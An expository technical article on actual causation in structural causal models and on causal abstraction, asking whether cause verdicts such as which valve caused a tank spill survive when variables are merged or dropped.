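# Whether actual-cause verdicts carry over between detailed world models and human concepts

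## Actual causes in structural causal models

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and another event that it brought about. For example, the claim that one man's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer is a claim of actual causation, while the claim that smoking causes lung cancer is a general one about kinds of events. Courts need claims of actual causation to settle liability, and engineers need them to explain faults. Since the philosopher David Lewis's work of 1973, most definitions have relied on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened otherwise. A widely used family of definitions evaluates the counterfactuals in a causal model, which is a list of variables with equations that connect them. The verdict on whether one event caused another then depends on which variables the model contains.

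Suppose a tank in a chemical plant overflows while two inlet valves are open, either of which alone would have let in enough liquid. The site manager describes the accident with three variables: whether valve 1 was open, whether valve 2 was open, and whether the tank spilled. In her description, the two open valves caused the spill together. The plant's control software has a fourth variable, the flow through the second pipe. Whenever valve 1 is open, pressure from the first pipe keeps the second pipe shut, so no liquid came through the second pipe that day. In the software's description, valve 1 caused the spill and valve 2 did not contribute. Both verdicts follow from the same definition of actual cause, and both descriptions are right that the tank spills exactly when at least one valve is open. But if a robot opened valve 2 after being told not to cause a spill, it violated the instruction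 under the manager's description but not under the software's.

### Models, contexts and interventions

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) divides the variables of a structural causal model into two groups. External variables take their values from outside the model. Every other variable, here called internal, has an equation that gives its value from the values of the others. If the equation is X = U + Y, then U = 2 and Y = 3 make X equal to 5. The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, so forcing X to 7 does not change Y. Halpern considers only acyclic models, in which the internal variables can be ordered so that none affects an earlier one.

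A context is a setting of the external variables. In an acyclic model, the context determines the actual value of every variable, because we can solve the equations in order. An intervention, written X ← x, replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. The counterfactual formula [X ← x]φ is true in a model M and context u, written (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x]φ, if φ holds when we apply the intervention to M and solve the equations in context u. In the manager's model, the equation for the spill is "valve 1 open or valve 2 open". So when both valves are open, the formula "if valve 1 were set to closed, the tank would still spill" is true.

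The choice of internal variables limits what can be a cause. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, give the example of a match that sets wood alight. If the model has no variable for oxygen, or has only an external one, oxygen cannot be a cause of the burning. If the model has an internal variable for oxygen, as in a study of fires on Mount Everest, oxygen might well be a cause.

### The modified definition

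The traditional legal test asks whether the effect would have failed to occur but for the candidate cause. A well-known example defeats it. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Had Suzy not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw fails the test, although nearly everyone would call it the cause. Halpern's remedy is to run the test while holding some other facts as they actually were. In his definition a set of events X = x is an actual cause of φ in a model and context when three conditions hold:

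- **AC1.** X = x and φ both actually happen.
- **AC2.** There is a set W of internal variables, with actual values w, and some alternative setting x′ of X, such that [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ is true. In words: changing the candidate while holding W at its actual values removes the effect.
- **AC3.** No smaller subset of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 excludes unnecessary events from a cause. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. A combination of W, w and x′ that satisfies AC2 is called a witness. When a cause consists of several events, each event is called part of a cause.

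Halpern models the bottle example with five variables: Suzy throws, Billy throws, Suzy's rock hits, Billy's rock hits the intact bottle, and the bottle shatters. Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's does not hit. Since Billy's rock did not in fact hit, we can hold that variable at "no" and set Suzy's throw to "no". The bottle then stays whole, so her throw is a cause. The same test fails for Billy's throw because it would require holding "Suzy's rock hits" at "no", and her rock did hit. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) describe a cause under this definition as a but-for cause conditional on some true fact. They also point out that several rival definitions exist, so a result proved for this one need not hold for the others.

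### The forest fire

In Halpern's basic example, an arsonist drops a lit match in a dry forest while lightning strikes a tree, and the forest burns down. The internal variables L (lightning), MD (match dropped) and FF (forest fire) are each 0 or 1, and the context sets L and MD to 1.

In the first case, the fire needs both the lightning and the match, so FF = min(L, MD). Setting either L or MD to 0 gives FF = 0 with nothing held fixed, so the lightning and the match are each a cause by themselves. The pair is not a cause, because AC3 excludes any set that contains a smaller cause.

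If either the lightning or the match is enough to start the fire, then FF = max(L, MD), and the match still starts the fire when L is set to 0. Holding MD at its actual value of 1 does not help, and AC2 does not permit setting it to 0 as part of W. Lightning alone is therefore not a cause, and by symmetry neither is the match. Setting both to 0 prevents the fire, while setting only one to 0 does not, so L = 1 and MD = 1 are jointly a cause and each is part of one. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause in his definition.

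He then enlarges this second model. Let A stand for "lightning only", B for "match only" and C for "both", and let the fire occur if any of the three holds. If we hold A and B at their actual value of 0 and remove the lightning, C becomes 0 and there is no fire. The lightning is therefore a cause by itself, and by symmetry so is the match. If we instead add only B, and let the fire occur when L or B holds, then holding B at 0 shows that the lightning is a cause, but the fire still occurs without the match under any choice of W.

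| Variables added to L, MD and FF | Equation for the fire | Lightning | Dropped match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | L or MD | Part of a cause | Part of a cause |
| A, B and C | A or B or C | Cause by itself | Cause by itself |
| B only | L or B | Cause by itself | Not even part of a cause |

In every row the fire occurs exactly when there is lightning or a match, yet the match gets three different verdicts. The last row has the same structure as the software's model of the tank, with flow through the second pipe in place of B. Halpern defends the variation by arguing that including variables for the mechanism suggests the modeler cares how the fire came about. This defence suits a modeler who picked the variables with the question in mind, but it is much weaker when the variables came from somewhere else, as the control software's did.

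### The 2005 definition

The definition that Halpern and Pearl published in 2005 shares AC1 and AC3 but has a more permissive and more complicated AC2. It splits the internal variables into a group Z, which contains the candidate X, and a group W. AC2(a) requires that some setting x′ of X and some setting w′ of W together remove the effect, and w′ need not be what actually happened. AC2(a) alone would make Billy's throw a cause of the broken bottle, because the bottle would not break without his throw if Suzy had not thrown. AC2(b) therefore requires that, with X back at its actual value x, the effect persists when any subset of W is set to its values in w′ and, at the same time, any subset of Z is set to its actual values. In a model with ten internal variables and a single candidate event, checking one proposed w′ can take 512 separate interventions.

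The requirement about subsets of W was added in response to a counterexample by Hopkins and Pearl to the earlier 2001 version, which required the effect to persist only when all of W is set to w′. In the example, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. A loads, B does not shoot, and C shoots. The 2001 version counts A's loading as a cause of the death because, if B had shot and C had not, the death would have depended on A's loading. The 2005 version blocks this by also considering the subset in which only C changes. B then still does not shoot, so the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, and AC2(b) fails.

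The modified definition needs no counterpart to AC2(b), because when W keeps its actual values, restoring X to its actual value reproduces the actual situation, in which the effect occurred. One witness is therefore enough to show that a single event is a cause, since AC3 holds automatically. For a joint cause, one must also show that no proper subset of it has a witness. Halpern proves that the modified definition is also easier to compute. Checking a proposed witness takes only polynomial time, whereas the 2005 version adds a second search over all the subsets in AC2(b). The difference also matters for comparing models, because a positive verdict under the 2005 definition depends on the results of many interventions, and two models might agree on only some of them.

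In the forest fire where either event suffices, the 2005 definition makes each event a cause by itself because, for example, the fire depends on the lightning when the match is set to 0. This definition gives the same answer whether the fire needs one event or both, while the modified definition distinguishes the two cases. AC3 always reduces a cause to a single event under the 2001 version, but *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) showed that it does not always do so under the 2005 version, contrary to what Halpern and Pearl had believed.

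Halpern also proves that anything that is part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both older ones, but the converse fails. Suppose that company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the modified definition, only A's dumping is a cause. Under the 2005 definition, B's dumping is not a cause if A's variable can take only the values 0 and 100, but it is a cause if that variable can also take some value between 21 and 79. The range of values that a modeler gives one variable can therefore change the verdict on another, even when the variables and the equation stay the same.

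### Degree of responsibility

A yes-or-no verdict does not distinguish a winning vote in an 11–0 election from one in a 6–5 election. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) proposes a graded measure based on the 2001 version of the definition. An event that is not a cause has degree of responsibility 0, and a cause has degree 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of variables in W that must be changed from their actual values before the effect depends on the event. At 6–5 each winning vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. At 11–0 five other voters must switch first, so each vote has degree 1/6.

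The degree of responsibility, like the verdict, depends on the choice of variables. In a model of the bottle that has only the two throws and the shattering, Suzy's throw has degree 1/2, because Billy's throw must change before hers becomes decisive. If the model also includes the hits, her degree is 1, because her throw is decisive when "Billy's rock hits" is held at its actual value, "no", and nothing else has to change first. Chockler and Halpern are uneasy about the situation this involves, in which Billy throws with perfect aim and misses a bottle that nobody else has hit. If that situation is ruled out as unreasonable, her degree goes back to 1/2.

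### What it would mean for a verdict to carry over

Halpern and Pearl state that a causal claim holds only relative to a model, and they call this "a feature of our model, not a bug". On their view, it moves the dispute to the right place, which is the choice of model. Adding detail to the model need not settle that choice. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) constructs a sequence of ever larger models in which each model preserves what the previous one implies about the previous model's variables, yet the answer to whether A = 1 causes B = 1 alternates between no and yes without end.

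That paper predates the modified definition, under which the instability is milder. A new variable is one more thing that a witness may hold fixed, so a larger model of this kind can turn a non-cause into a cause, but a single-event cause keeps its witness and remains a cause. Part of a multi-event cause can still lose its status. In the last row of the table, the lightning acquired a witness of its own, so AC3 excluded the match. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) offers the intuition that verdicts stay the same when the added variables create no new causal path, but leaves a full mathematical characterization to future work.

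The software's model of the tank contains the manager's three variables and one more. Two models of the same situation may also share few variables or none, as when one describes an election voter by voter and the other by groups of voters. Comparing such models requires an abstraction map, a function that sends each complete state of the detailed, low-level model to a state of the coarse, high-level one. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, gave formal conditions for such maps and left actual causation across models to future research.

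A verdict can carry over between models in three senses, and the examples so far show that it can carry over in one sense but not another. First, a high-level cause may have a low-level counterpart, meaning a corresponding event or set of events that is itself a cause in the detailed model. The manager's valve 2 is part of a cause in her model but has no such counterpart in the software's. Second, a low-level cause may appear in the high-level model. Suzy's rock hitting the bottle is a cause of the shattering in the five-variable model, but a model with only the throws has no variable for the hit. Third, the degree of responsibility may be the same in both models, though it can differ even when the yes-or-no verdict is the same. Under the definition that Chockler and Halpern use, Suzy's throw is a cause in both models of the bottle, with degree 1/2 in the coarse one and 1 in the detailed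 one.

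## When one causal model is an abstraction of another

A high-level causal model is an abstraction of a low-level one when intervening on the low-level model and then summarizing the result gives the same high-level state as translating the intervention and performing it on the high-level model. With total cholesterol as the summary, the two results can differ. In early trials, diets that raised total cholesterol sometimes increased heart disease and sometimes reduced it. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) traces the conflict to the choice of variable. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Two diets can raise the sum by the same amount, one through LDL and the other through HDL, and have opposite effects, so no high-level equation for the effect of total cholesterol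 can be right for both diets.

### Exact transformations

Rubenstein and colleagues give each model a probability distribution over its contexts and a set of allowed interventions, which are the interventions on which the two models must agree. An exact transformation then consists of two maps: an abstraction map τ on states, and an intervention map ω, which takes each allowed low-level intervention to an allowed high-level one. Let P_L(i) be the distribution over complete low-level states after the intervention i, and let P_H be the same for the high-level model. The maps form an exact transformation if, for every allowed low-level intervention i,

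τ(P_L(i)) = P_H(ω(i)).

On the left, we intervene in the detailed model and then summarize each possible outcome. On the right, we translate the intervention and carry it out in the coarse model.

The definition also requires every allowed high-level intervention to be the translation under ω of some low-level one, since otherwise nobody could carry it out in the detailed system. And ω must preserve order, meaning that if one intervention extends another by setting further variables, its translation must include the translation of the smaller one. To show why, Rubenstein and colleagues take a random number X₁, a second number X₂ that always equals −X₁, and X₃ = X₁ + X₂ + noise. The high-level model keeps only X₃ and the sum of X₁ and X₂. In the untouched low-level system the sum is always 0, which matches a high-level model in which somebody has set the sum to 0. Setting X₂ to 0 leaves a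 random sum, which matches an untouched high-level model. The consistency equation holds, but the order condition excludes this ω because it translates "do nothing" into setting the sum to 0, and setting X₂ to 0 into "do nothing".

Their main example of a successful summary is averaging. Suppose n variables W₁, …, Wₙ influence m variables Z₁, …, Zₘ, each Z is a weighted sum of the Ws plus noise, and the weights leading out of each W add up to the same number a. Raising any W by one unit then raises the total of the Zs by a, so the mean of the Zs is a·n/m times the mean of the Ws, plus the mean noise. (Rubenstein and colleagues give the factor as a/m, but Beckers and Halpern give a·n/m when they restate the example, which is algebraically correct.) The transformation is exact if the allowed interventions set all the Ws, all the Zs, or both. Rubenstein and colleagues warn that it would stop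 being exact if we allowed more interventions.

Exact transformations compose, so an abstraction of an abstraction is again an exact transformation of the original model. But they compare distributions, while an actual-cause verdict concerns one context. Suppose Y copies the bit X if a fair coin lands heads and takes the opposite value if it lands tails. In a second model, Y is 1 on heads and 0 on tails, whatever X is. Whether we set X, Y, both or neither, the two models give the same distribution over X and Y, so each is an exact transformation of the other with every intervention allowed. Yet changing X always changes Y in the first model and never does in the second, so the value of X is an actual cause of the value of Y in every context of the first model and in no context of the second. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they have not dealt with counterfactual reasoning, which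 actual causation depends on.

### Voters and groups of voters

Beckers and Halpern illustrate the definitions with an election. Ninety-nine voters vote for or against a proposition, and the campaign for it can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The low-level model has a variable Xᵢ for each vote (1 for, 0 against), variables A₁ and A₂ for the advertisements, and a variable T for the number of votes in favor. The voters fall into three groups of 33, for instance older wealthy voters, soccer moms and young singles, and members of the same group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities. The high-level model keeps A₁ and A₂, replaces the 99 votes by three group totals G₁, G₂ and G₃, and replaces T by a binary variable T′ for the winner. If a simple majority decides, the abstraction map is

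τ(a₁, a₂, x₁, …, x₉₉, t) = (a₁, a₂, x₁ + … + x₃₃, x₃₄ + … + x₆₆, x₆₇ + … + x₉₉, [t ≥ 50]),

where [t ≥ 50] is 1 if t is at least 50 and 0 otherwise. The map takes 2⁹⁹ possible patterns of votes to 39,304 possible triples of totals.

Beckers and Halpern first allow interventions only on the advertisements, and ω leaves these unchanged. Each voter has an external variable that fixes how he or she would vote under each of the four combinations of advertisements. The high-level model needs only each group's total under each combination. If ten members of a group always vote in favor and five more do so only when the first advertisement runs, the totals are 10 with no advertisement, 15 with the first, 10 with the second and 15 with both. Whichever combination we set, counting the individual votes gives the same totals as the high-level model.

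Forcing voter 3 to vote in favor raises her group's total by one if she would have voted against, and otherwise leaves it the same. No single setting of G₁ describes both outcomes, so Beckers and Halpern leave this intervention out of the allowed set.

### Agreement in every context

Beckers and Halpern argue that exact transformations are too permissive, because a well-chosen distribution can hide differences between models. They take two unrelated deterministic models. In each, they allow only the empty intervention, which changes nothing, and give probability 1 to a single context. The map τ sends every state of one model to the state the other reaches in its chosen context. Both sides of the consistency equation then put all their probability on that state, so each model is an exact transformation of the other.

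Their remedy is the uniform transformation. For every distribution over low-level contexts, there must be a distribution over high-level contexts that satisfies the consistency equation. They prove that this is equivalent to having a context map κ, from low-level to high-level contexts, such that for every low-level context u and allowed intervention i,

τ(L(u, i)) = H(κ(u), ω(i)).

Here L(u, i) is the complete state that the low-level model reaches in context u after intervention i, and H gives the corresponding state of the high-level model. The condition no longer involves probabilities, and the two models must match in every context. The copying model and its rival fail this test. If the coin is certain to land heads, Y follows X under every intervention in the copying model, but no distribution over the coin makes Y follow X in the rival.

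The two unrelated models, however, do meet the definition of a uniform transformation, although Beckers and Halpern write that neither is a uniform transformation of the other. Their τ is constant, so it sends every low-level state to the same high-level state. Whatever distribution we choose for the low-level contexts, giving probability 1 to the right high-level context reproduces that state. A condition they add later excludes this pair by requiring τ to reach every high-level state.

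### Deriving the intervention map from the state map

Uniform transformations have a further weakness because τ and ω are chosen separately. Let X₁ and X₂ be bits. In one model, X₁ is set from outside and X₂ copies it. In another, outside factors set X₁ and X₂ independently. Suppose the only interventions allowed are those that set X₁ in the copying model and those that set both bits to the same value in the independent model. Let τ be the identity, and let ω map setting X₁ to x to setting both bits to x. Both interventions leave both bits equal to x, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other. But when both bits are 1, X₁ = 1 is an actual cause of X₂ = 1 in the copying model and not in the independent one.

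If τ changes nothing, ω should not change anything either. Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ. An intervention X ← x on a set of low-level variables leaves open every complete state in which X has the value x. Call this set of states Rst(x). The translated intervention Y ← y must leave open exactly the high-level states that summarize them:

ω_τ(X ← x) = Y ← y if and only if τ(Rst(x)) = Rst(y).

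At most one Y ← y can satisfy this. If none does, the low-level intervention has no translation. In the election, setting the votes of all 33 members of the first group determines G₁, so the translation sets G₁ to that value. Forcing only voter 3 to vote in favor still allows G₁ to take any value from 1 to 33. No high-level intervention restricts G₁ to that range, so this low-level intervention has no translation. One low-level variable may also correspond to several high-level ones. In an example from *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025), setting X₁ to 1 translates into setting both Y₁ and Y₂ to 0.

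Beckers and Halpern call the high-level model a τ-abstraction of the low-level one if three conditions hold: the map τ reaches every high-level state, some context map κ that reaches every high-level context satisfies the equation above, and the allowed high-level interventions are exactly the translations of the allowed low-level ones. The requirement on τ rules out another of their examples, in which the "high-level" model is more detailed than the low-level one because it has an extra on-off variable. The high-level equations are arbitrary when this variable is off, but τ maps every low-level state to one where it is on.

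### Strong and constructive abstraction

A τ-abstraction may still allow very few interventions. Suppose the low-level equations are X = U and Y = X, the high-level equations are Y = U and X = Y, and τ is the identity. If only the empty intervention is allowed, the second model is a τ-abstraction of the first, even though the arrow between X and Y is reversed. In Beckers and Halpern's strong abstraction, the modeler cannot choose which interventions to allow. Every low-level intervention with a translation under ω_τ is allowed, and the translations must include every possible high-level intervention. Some useful summaries fail the second requirement, such as counting the black pixels in each of two overlapping halves of a grid.

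A constructive abstraction also requires τ to have a particular form. The low-level variables divide into cells, one for each high-level variable, plus a possibly empty group of dropped variables. Each high-level variable is a function of its own cell alone. In the election, A₁ and A₂ each have a cell of one variable, each group total has a cell of 33 votes, and the cell of T′ contains only T. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) points out that specifying the function for each cell is enough to determine τ. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstractions to be the most common kind in practice.

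*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) breaks a constructive abstraction into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable. In the election, merging the 33 votes of a group produces one variable with 2³³ possible values, one for each pattern of votes. Merging all the patterns that have the same total leaves 34 values. This second merge is legitimate because T depends only on the totals. If one voter's ballot counted double, patterns with the same total could produce different winners, and the group total would fail as total cholesterol did.

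Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps under a few minor technical conditions, but did not prove it. A small example shows that some such condition is necessary. Two signals, X₁ and X₂, travel over two wires, and a switch decides which signal goes over which wire. The high-level model has the two signals as sent and the two as received, and each received signal equals the one sent. To read received signal 1, we must look at the switch and then at the wire it selects. Every high-level intervention has a low-level match, since we can set the switch and then the relevant wire, and the two models agree on every intervention that has a translation. But both received signals depend on the switch, so they cannot have the separate cells that a constructive abstraction requires. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues allow a one-to-one translation of the low-level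 state into new variables before the grouping. If we describe the wires by which signal they carry, the received signals become variables, and the switch can be dropped.

### Interventions on part of a cell

The formula for ω_τ causes a difficulty when an intervention sets only part of a cell. Beckers and Halpern write that, in the averages example with real-valued variables, ω_τ is defined only for interventions that set all the Ws, all the Zs, or both. But if we set only W₁ to 5, the other Ws can still take any real values, so the mean of the Ws can still be any real number and every high-level state remains possible. The empty high-level intervention also leaves every state possible, so the formula translates setting W₁ to 5 into doing nothing.

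Read this way, the formula implies that averaging is not a strong abstraction, and so not a constructive one, although Beckers and Halpern list it as constructive. If the only two Ws are W₁ = 1 and W₂ = 3, their mean is 2. Setting W₁ to 5 raises the mean to 4, but it translates into no intervention on the high-level model, where the mean is still 2. This reading is not overly literal, since Beckers and Halpern use the same reasoning in an example about the energy of a falling object, where setting only the mass translates into the empty intervention. The election example avoids the problem only because fixing some of the votes in a group always rules out some totals.

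The difficulty remains even if every variable has finitely many values. Suppose a high-level model of the tank has one variable for "at least one inlet valve is open", whose cell contains both valves. Closing valve 1 leaves both values of this variable possible, since valve 2 may be open or closed, so it translates into doing nothing in the high-level model. But if valve 1 was the only open valve, closing it changes the high-level variable.

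Dropped variables cause the same problem. The manager's model of the tank omits the software's variable for the flow through the second pipe. The software's states in which that flow is blocked still map under τ to every combination of valves and spill, so blocking it also translates into doing nothing. But if only valve 2 is open, blocking the flow prevents the spill. Under the literal definition, the manager's model is therefore not a strong abstraction of the software's, even though it correctly predicts what happens whenever somebody sets the valves.

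Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, repeat the formula and explain that the set of allowed interventions is meant to exclude low-level interventions that are "only a partial intervention on a high-level variable". The formula excludes some of these but translates others into no high-level intervention.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, avoid the problem by starting from the cells. For each high-level variable they specify a cell and a function from the cell's values to the variable's values. The function may be undefined for some values of the cell, but it must reach every value of the high-level variable. The allowed low-level interventions are those that set one or more whole cells, and ω applies the functions cell by cell. The high-level model is a constructive abstraction if, for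 every such intervention i to which the functions apply,

τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)),

where Run(M, i) is the state that the model M reaches after the intervention i. They treat a context as one more intervention, which sets the input variables, so the equation covers every context as well. Below, "constructive abstraction" always has this whole-cell meaning.

Averaging now qualifies as an abstraction, because the whole-cell interventions are exactly the ones that Rubenstein and colleagues allowed. The manager's model also qualifies as an abstraction of the software's. Geiger, Harding and Icard's example, in which a small neural network implements a logic circuit, would have failed under the older formula, because one variable of the circuit records whether two units of the network have equal values, and setting only one unit does not determine whether they are equal.

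The restriction to whole cells is less limiting than it may seem. In any one context, setting part of a cell has the same result as setting the whole cell with the remaining variables at the values they would have taken anyway. For example, setting W₁ to 5 when W₂ is 3 is equivalent to setting the pair to (5, 3), which corresponds to setting the mean to 4. The matching high-level intervention varies by context, but an actual-cause verdict concerns only one context. This substitution doesn't work for dropped variables, because no high-level variable summarizes them. Only setting the spill variable itself reproduces the effect of blocking the flow.

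### Matching each mechanism

The definitions so far compare the states that the two models reach. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, define a stronger notion that also compares the models' mechanisms. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine, and treat each variable's equation as a mechanism with inputs and an output.

Lorenz and Tull distinguish two directions in which an abstraction can relate interventions. An upward abstraction translates particular low-level interventions into high-level ones, as ω does. A downward abstraction maps a high-level question, such as what happens when we set G₁, to a low-level one, such as what happens when we set all 33 votes in the cell. Setting G₁ to 20 corresponds to 573,166,440 different patterns of votes, so choosing one of them would be arbitrary, but the downward map only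 needs to specify the cell. They argue that constructive abstraction is more fundamentally downward, although most authors present it as upward.

In a mechanism-level abstraction, each high-level mechanism c also has a counterpart π(c), which is an arrangement of low-level mechanisms. Its inputs are the cells of c's inputs, and its output is the cell of c's output. The requirement is

c ∘ τ = τ ∘ π(c),

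where ∘ means that we apply the right-hand function first. Summarizing the inputs and applying the high-level equation must give the same result as running the low-level arrangement and summarizing its output.

A constructive abstraction can lack such counterparts. Suppose a device encrypts a message bit X with a key bit Z. It stores Y₁, which is 1 exactly when X and Z differ, and Y₂, a copy of Z. The high-level model has the message X, the key Z and the stored message Y, with the equation Y = X. The abstraction map decrypts the stored pair by setting Y to 1 exactly when Y₁ and Y₂ differ. The two models agree whenever we set the message, the key or the stored pair, so the abstraction is constructive. But the high-level mechanism for Y has only X as an input, while the low-level mechanisms that produce the pair also need the key. If the key is an input to the device, no combination of low-level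 mechanisms can compute the stored pair from X alone. The high-level model has a mechanism-level counterpart only if we list Z as an input of Y, even though the equation for Y ignores it.

Under the stronger notion, therefore, the models' outputs agree and each high-level equation corresponds to an identifiable part of the low-level model. Lorenz and Tull prove that this notion is equivalent to certain conditions on how the low-level variables divide into cells. They leave open how often typical abstractions meet these conditions and how much it matters when an abstraction does not.

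### Agreement covers only the allowed interventions

All these definitions require agreement only on a set of allowed interventions. Beckers and Halpern describe these as the interventions we care about for some reason, such as those under our control. This limits the comparison between the models, not the system itself. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) notes that in the usual setting of causal inference, the low-level model stands for nature, and every possible intervention on it is well defined.

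The limit matters for actual causation because testing a witness requires an intervention. If the comparison does not allow that intervention, we cannot infer its result from the agreement between the models.

The tank example shows how much verdicts can differ even when the two models agree under every allowed intervention. The software's model differs from the manager's only in having an extra variable for the flow through the second pipe. We can leave each of the manager's three variables alone or set it to either of its two values, which gives 27 whole-cell interventions, counting the empty one. The valves have four possible starting positions, and in all 108 combinations the two models give the same valve positions and the same spill. The abstraction even satisfies the mechanism-level condition, because the software's mechanisms for the flow and the spill together correspond to the manager's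 mechanism for the spill.

Yet the two models disagree about whether valve 2 is part of a cause. The disagreement comes from a witness that closes valve 1 while holding the flow through the second pipe at zero. That flow is a dropped variable, so the witness is not among the 27 interventions on which the models must agree.

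## Which verdicts carry over when variables are merged or dropped

Some verdicts must be the same in a detailed model and its abstraction, because the two models agree on the interventions that establish them. Beckers and Halpern left open how actual causation works across structural causal models, and no later paper appears to have settled the question. The two arguments below are therefore original derivations from the definitions, not published theorems. In related formalisms, *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement* (2024) proves transfer for transition systems, and *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) proves it for systems that also involve chance.

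Both arguments assume a constructive abstraction in the whole-cell sense, where each cell has a function defined on all its possible contents. They use the modified (2015) definition of actual cause unless stated otherwise.

To translate an effect φ about the high-level variables, let φ_L be the statement that the low-level state has a summary satisfying φ. In the election, "the proposition wins" becomes "T is at least 50", which is the disjunction of T = 50, T = 51, and so on up to T = 99. The 2015 definition allows this because an effect can be any Boolean combination of events, but it requires a cause to be a set of specific events. The counterpart of "group 1 cast 20 votes in favor" therefore has to consist of particular votes. Halpern and Pass generalize the definition so that a cause can also be a disjunction.

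### From a high-level cause down to its cell

Each low-level context u corresponds to a high-level context κ(u). If a single event Y = y is an actual cause of φ in the high-level model in κ(u), then some non-empty set of events within the cell of Y is an actual cause of φ_L in the low-level model in u.

1. Take a high-level witness. It consists of an alternative value y′ and a set W of variables held at their actual values w, such that H(κ(u), Y ← y′, W ← w) violates φ.
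2. Lift it to whole cells. Choose a content z′ of Y's cell that summarizes to y′, which is possible because the cell's function reaches every value of Y. Hold every low-level variable in the cells of W at its actual value. These values summarize to w, because the two models agree when nobody intervenes.
3. Apply the abstraction equation. The lifted intervention sets whole cells only, so the low-level state it produces summarizes to the high-level state in step 1, which violates φ. The low-level state therefore violates φ_L. The actual events in Y's cell, taken together, satisfy AC1 and AC2.
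4. Shrink the set. Among all subsets of these events that satisfy AC2, take one with the fewest members. It satisfies AC3 as well. It cannot be empty, because holding variables at their actual values without changing anything reproduces the actual situation, in which φ_L is true.

Step 2 relies on every high-level intervention having a whole-cell match. Lorenz and Tull prove that, when the cells of the high-level inputs contain exactly the low-level inputs, a constructive abstraction is the same thing as a downward abstraction with this property, meaning one that takes each high-level intervention to the corresponding cells.

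The argument shows that a counterpart exists but does not identify it, and there may be several. In the example from Geiger and colleagues, a logic circuit has four binary inputs. The variable B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, B₂ is 1 if the last two are equal, and C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. When all inputs are 0, B₁ = 1 is a cause of C = 1, since setting B₁ to 0 makes C 0. In the neural network that implements the circuit, the cell of B₁ contains two units, and B₁ is 1 when their values are equal. Both units are at 0, and raising either one to 1 makes them unequal and pushes the network's output above zero, which corresponds to C = 0. So B₁ = 1 has two counterparts, one for each unit at 0. The two together are not a cause, because the pair is not minimal.

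The low-level counterpart of a high-level cause also depends on which low-level model we choose. In the high-level model of the tank with a single variable for "at least one inlet valve is open", that variable is a cause of the spill when both valves are open. Its counterpart is the pair of open valves in the manager's model, but valve 1 alone in the control software's model.

### Joint causes and the two throws

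If several high-level events are jointly a cause, we can lift their witness in the same way. The events in all their cells together then satisfy AC2, so some subset of those events is a low-level cause. That subset may leave out every event in one of the cells, so part of the joint cause may have no low-level counterpart.

This happens with Suzy and Billy. We can drop the two hit variables from the detailed, five-variable model by a method that Rubenstein and colleagues prove correct for variables on which no allowed intervention acts: remove the variable's equation, and substitute it wherever the variable occurs in other equations. With ST and BT for the throws, SH and BH for the hits and BS for the shattering, this gives

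BS = SH ∨ BH = ST ∨ (BT ∧ ¬ST) = ST ∨ BT.

Removing the other variables from the detailed model leaves a model with only the throws and the bottle. The two models agree on every causal formula that mentions only these variables. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* proves this for any enlargement of a model that preserves the relations among the old variables. A high-level witness is such a formula, so it also holds in the detailed model.

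In the coarse model, neither throw is a cause by itself, but the two throws are jointly a cause. Setting both throws to "no" also keeps the bottle whole in the detailed model, but there the pair is not minimal, because Suzy's throw alone satisfies AC2 when we hold BH at its actual value of 0. No other cause in the detailed model contains Billy's throw either. The bottle stays whole only if we set BS directly or both hit variables are 0. With BH held at 0, changing either Suzy's throw or SH is enough. Any set that contains Billy's throw and prevents the shattering therefore contains a smaller set that also prevents it. Billy's throw is thus part of a cause in the coarse model but not in the detailed one, like the manager's valve 2.

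The same thing can happen to people who opposed the outcome. In an example Halpern takes from Glymour and others, five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up. If voters 1 and 2 agree, their choice wins. If voters 2 to 5 agree and voter 1 differs, voter 1's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. Voters 1 and 2 vote for the round-up and the other three vote against it, so the round-up goes ahead.

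In a model with only the votes and the outcome, Halpern finds that voter 1's vote is the only cause by itself, but the votes of voters 2 and 3 are jointly a cause. This is because if both had voted the other way, the majority rule would have applied and the round-up would have lost 3–2, while neither change alone would have affected the outcome. The same is true of voter 2 with voter 4 or 5, so each of the three voters who opposed the round-up is part of a cause of it.

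Halpern's richer model adds a variable for each rule, which records whether the rule applies and what outcome it gives. Voter 2's vote is now a cause by itself, because if we hold the second rule inactive and change that vote, the majority rejects the round-up 4–1. The pairs are no longer minimal, and the three opposing votes are not part of any cause.

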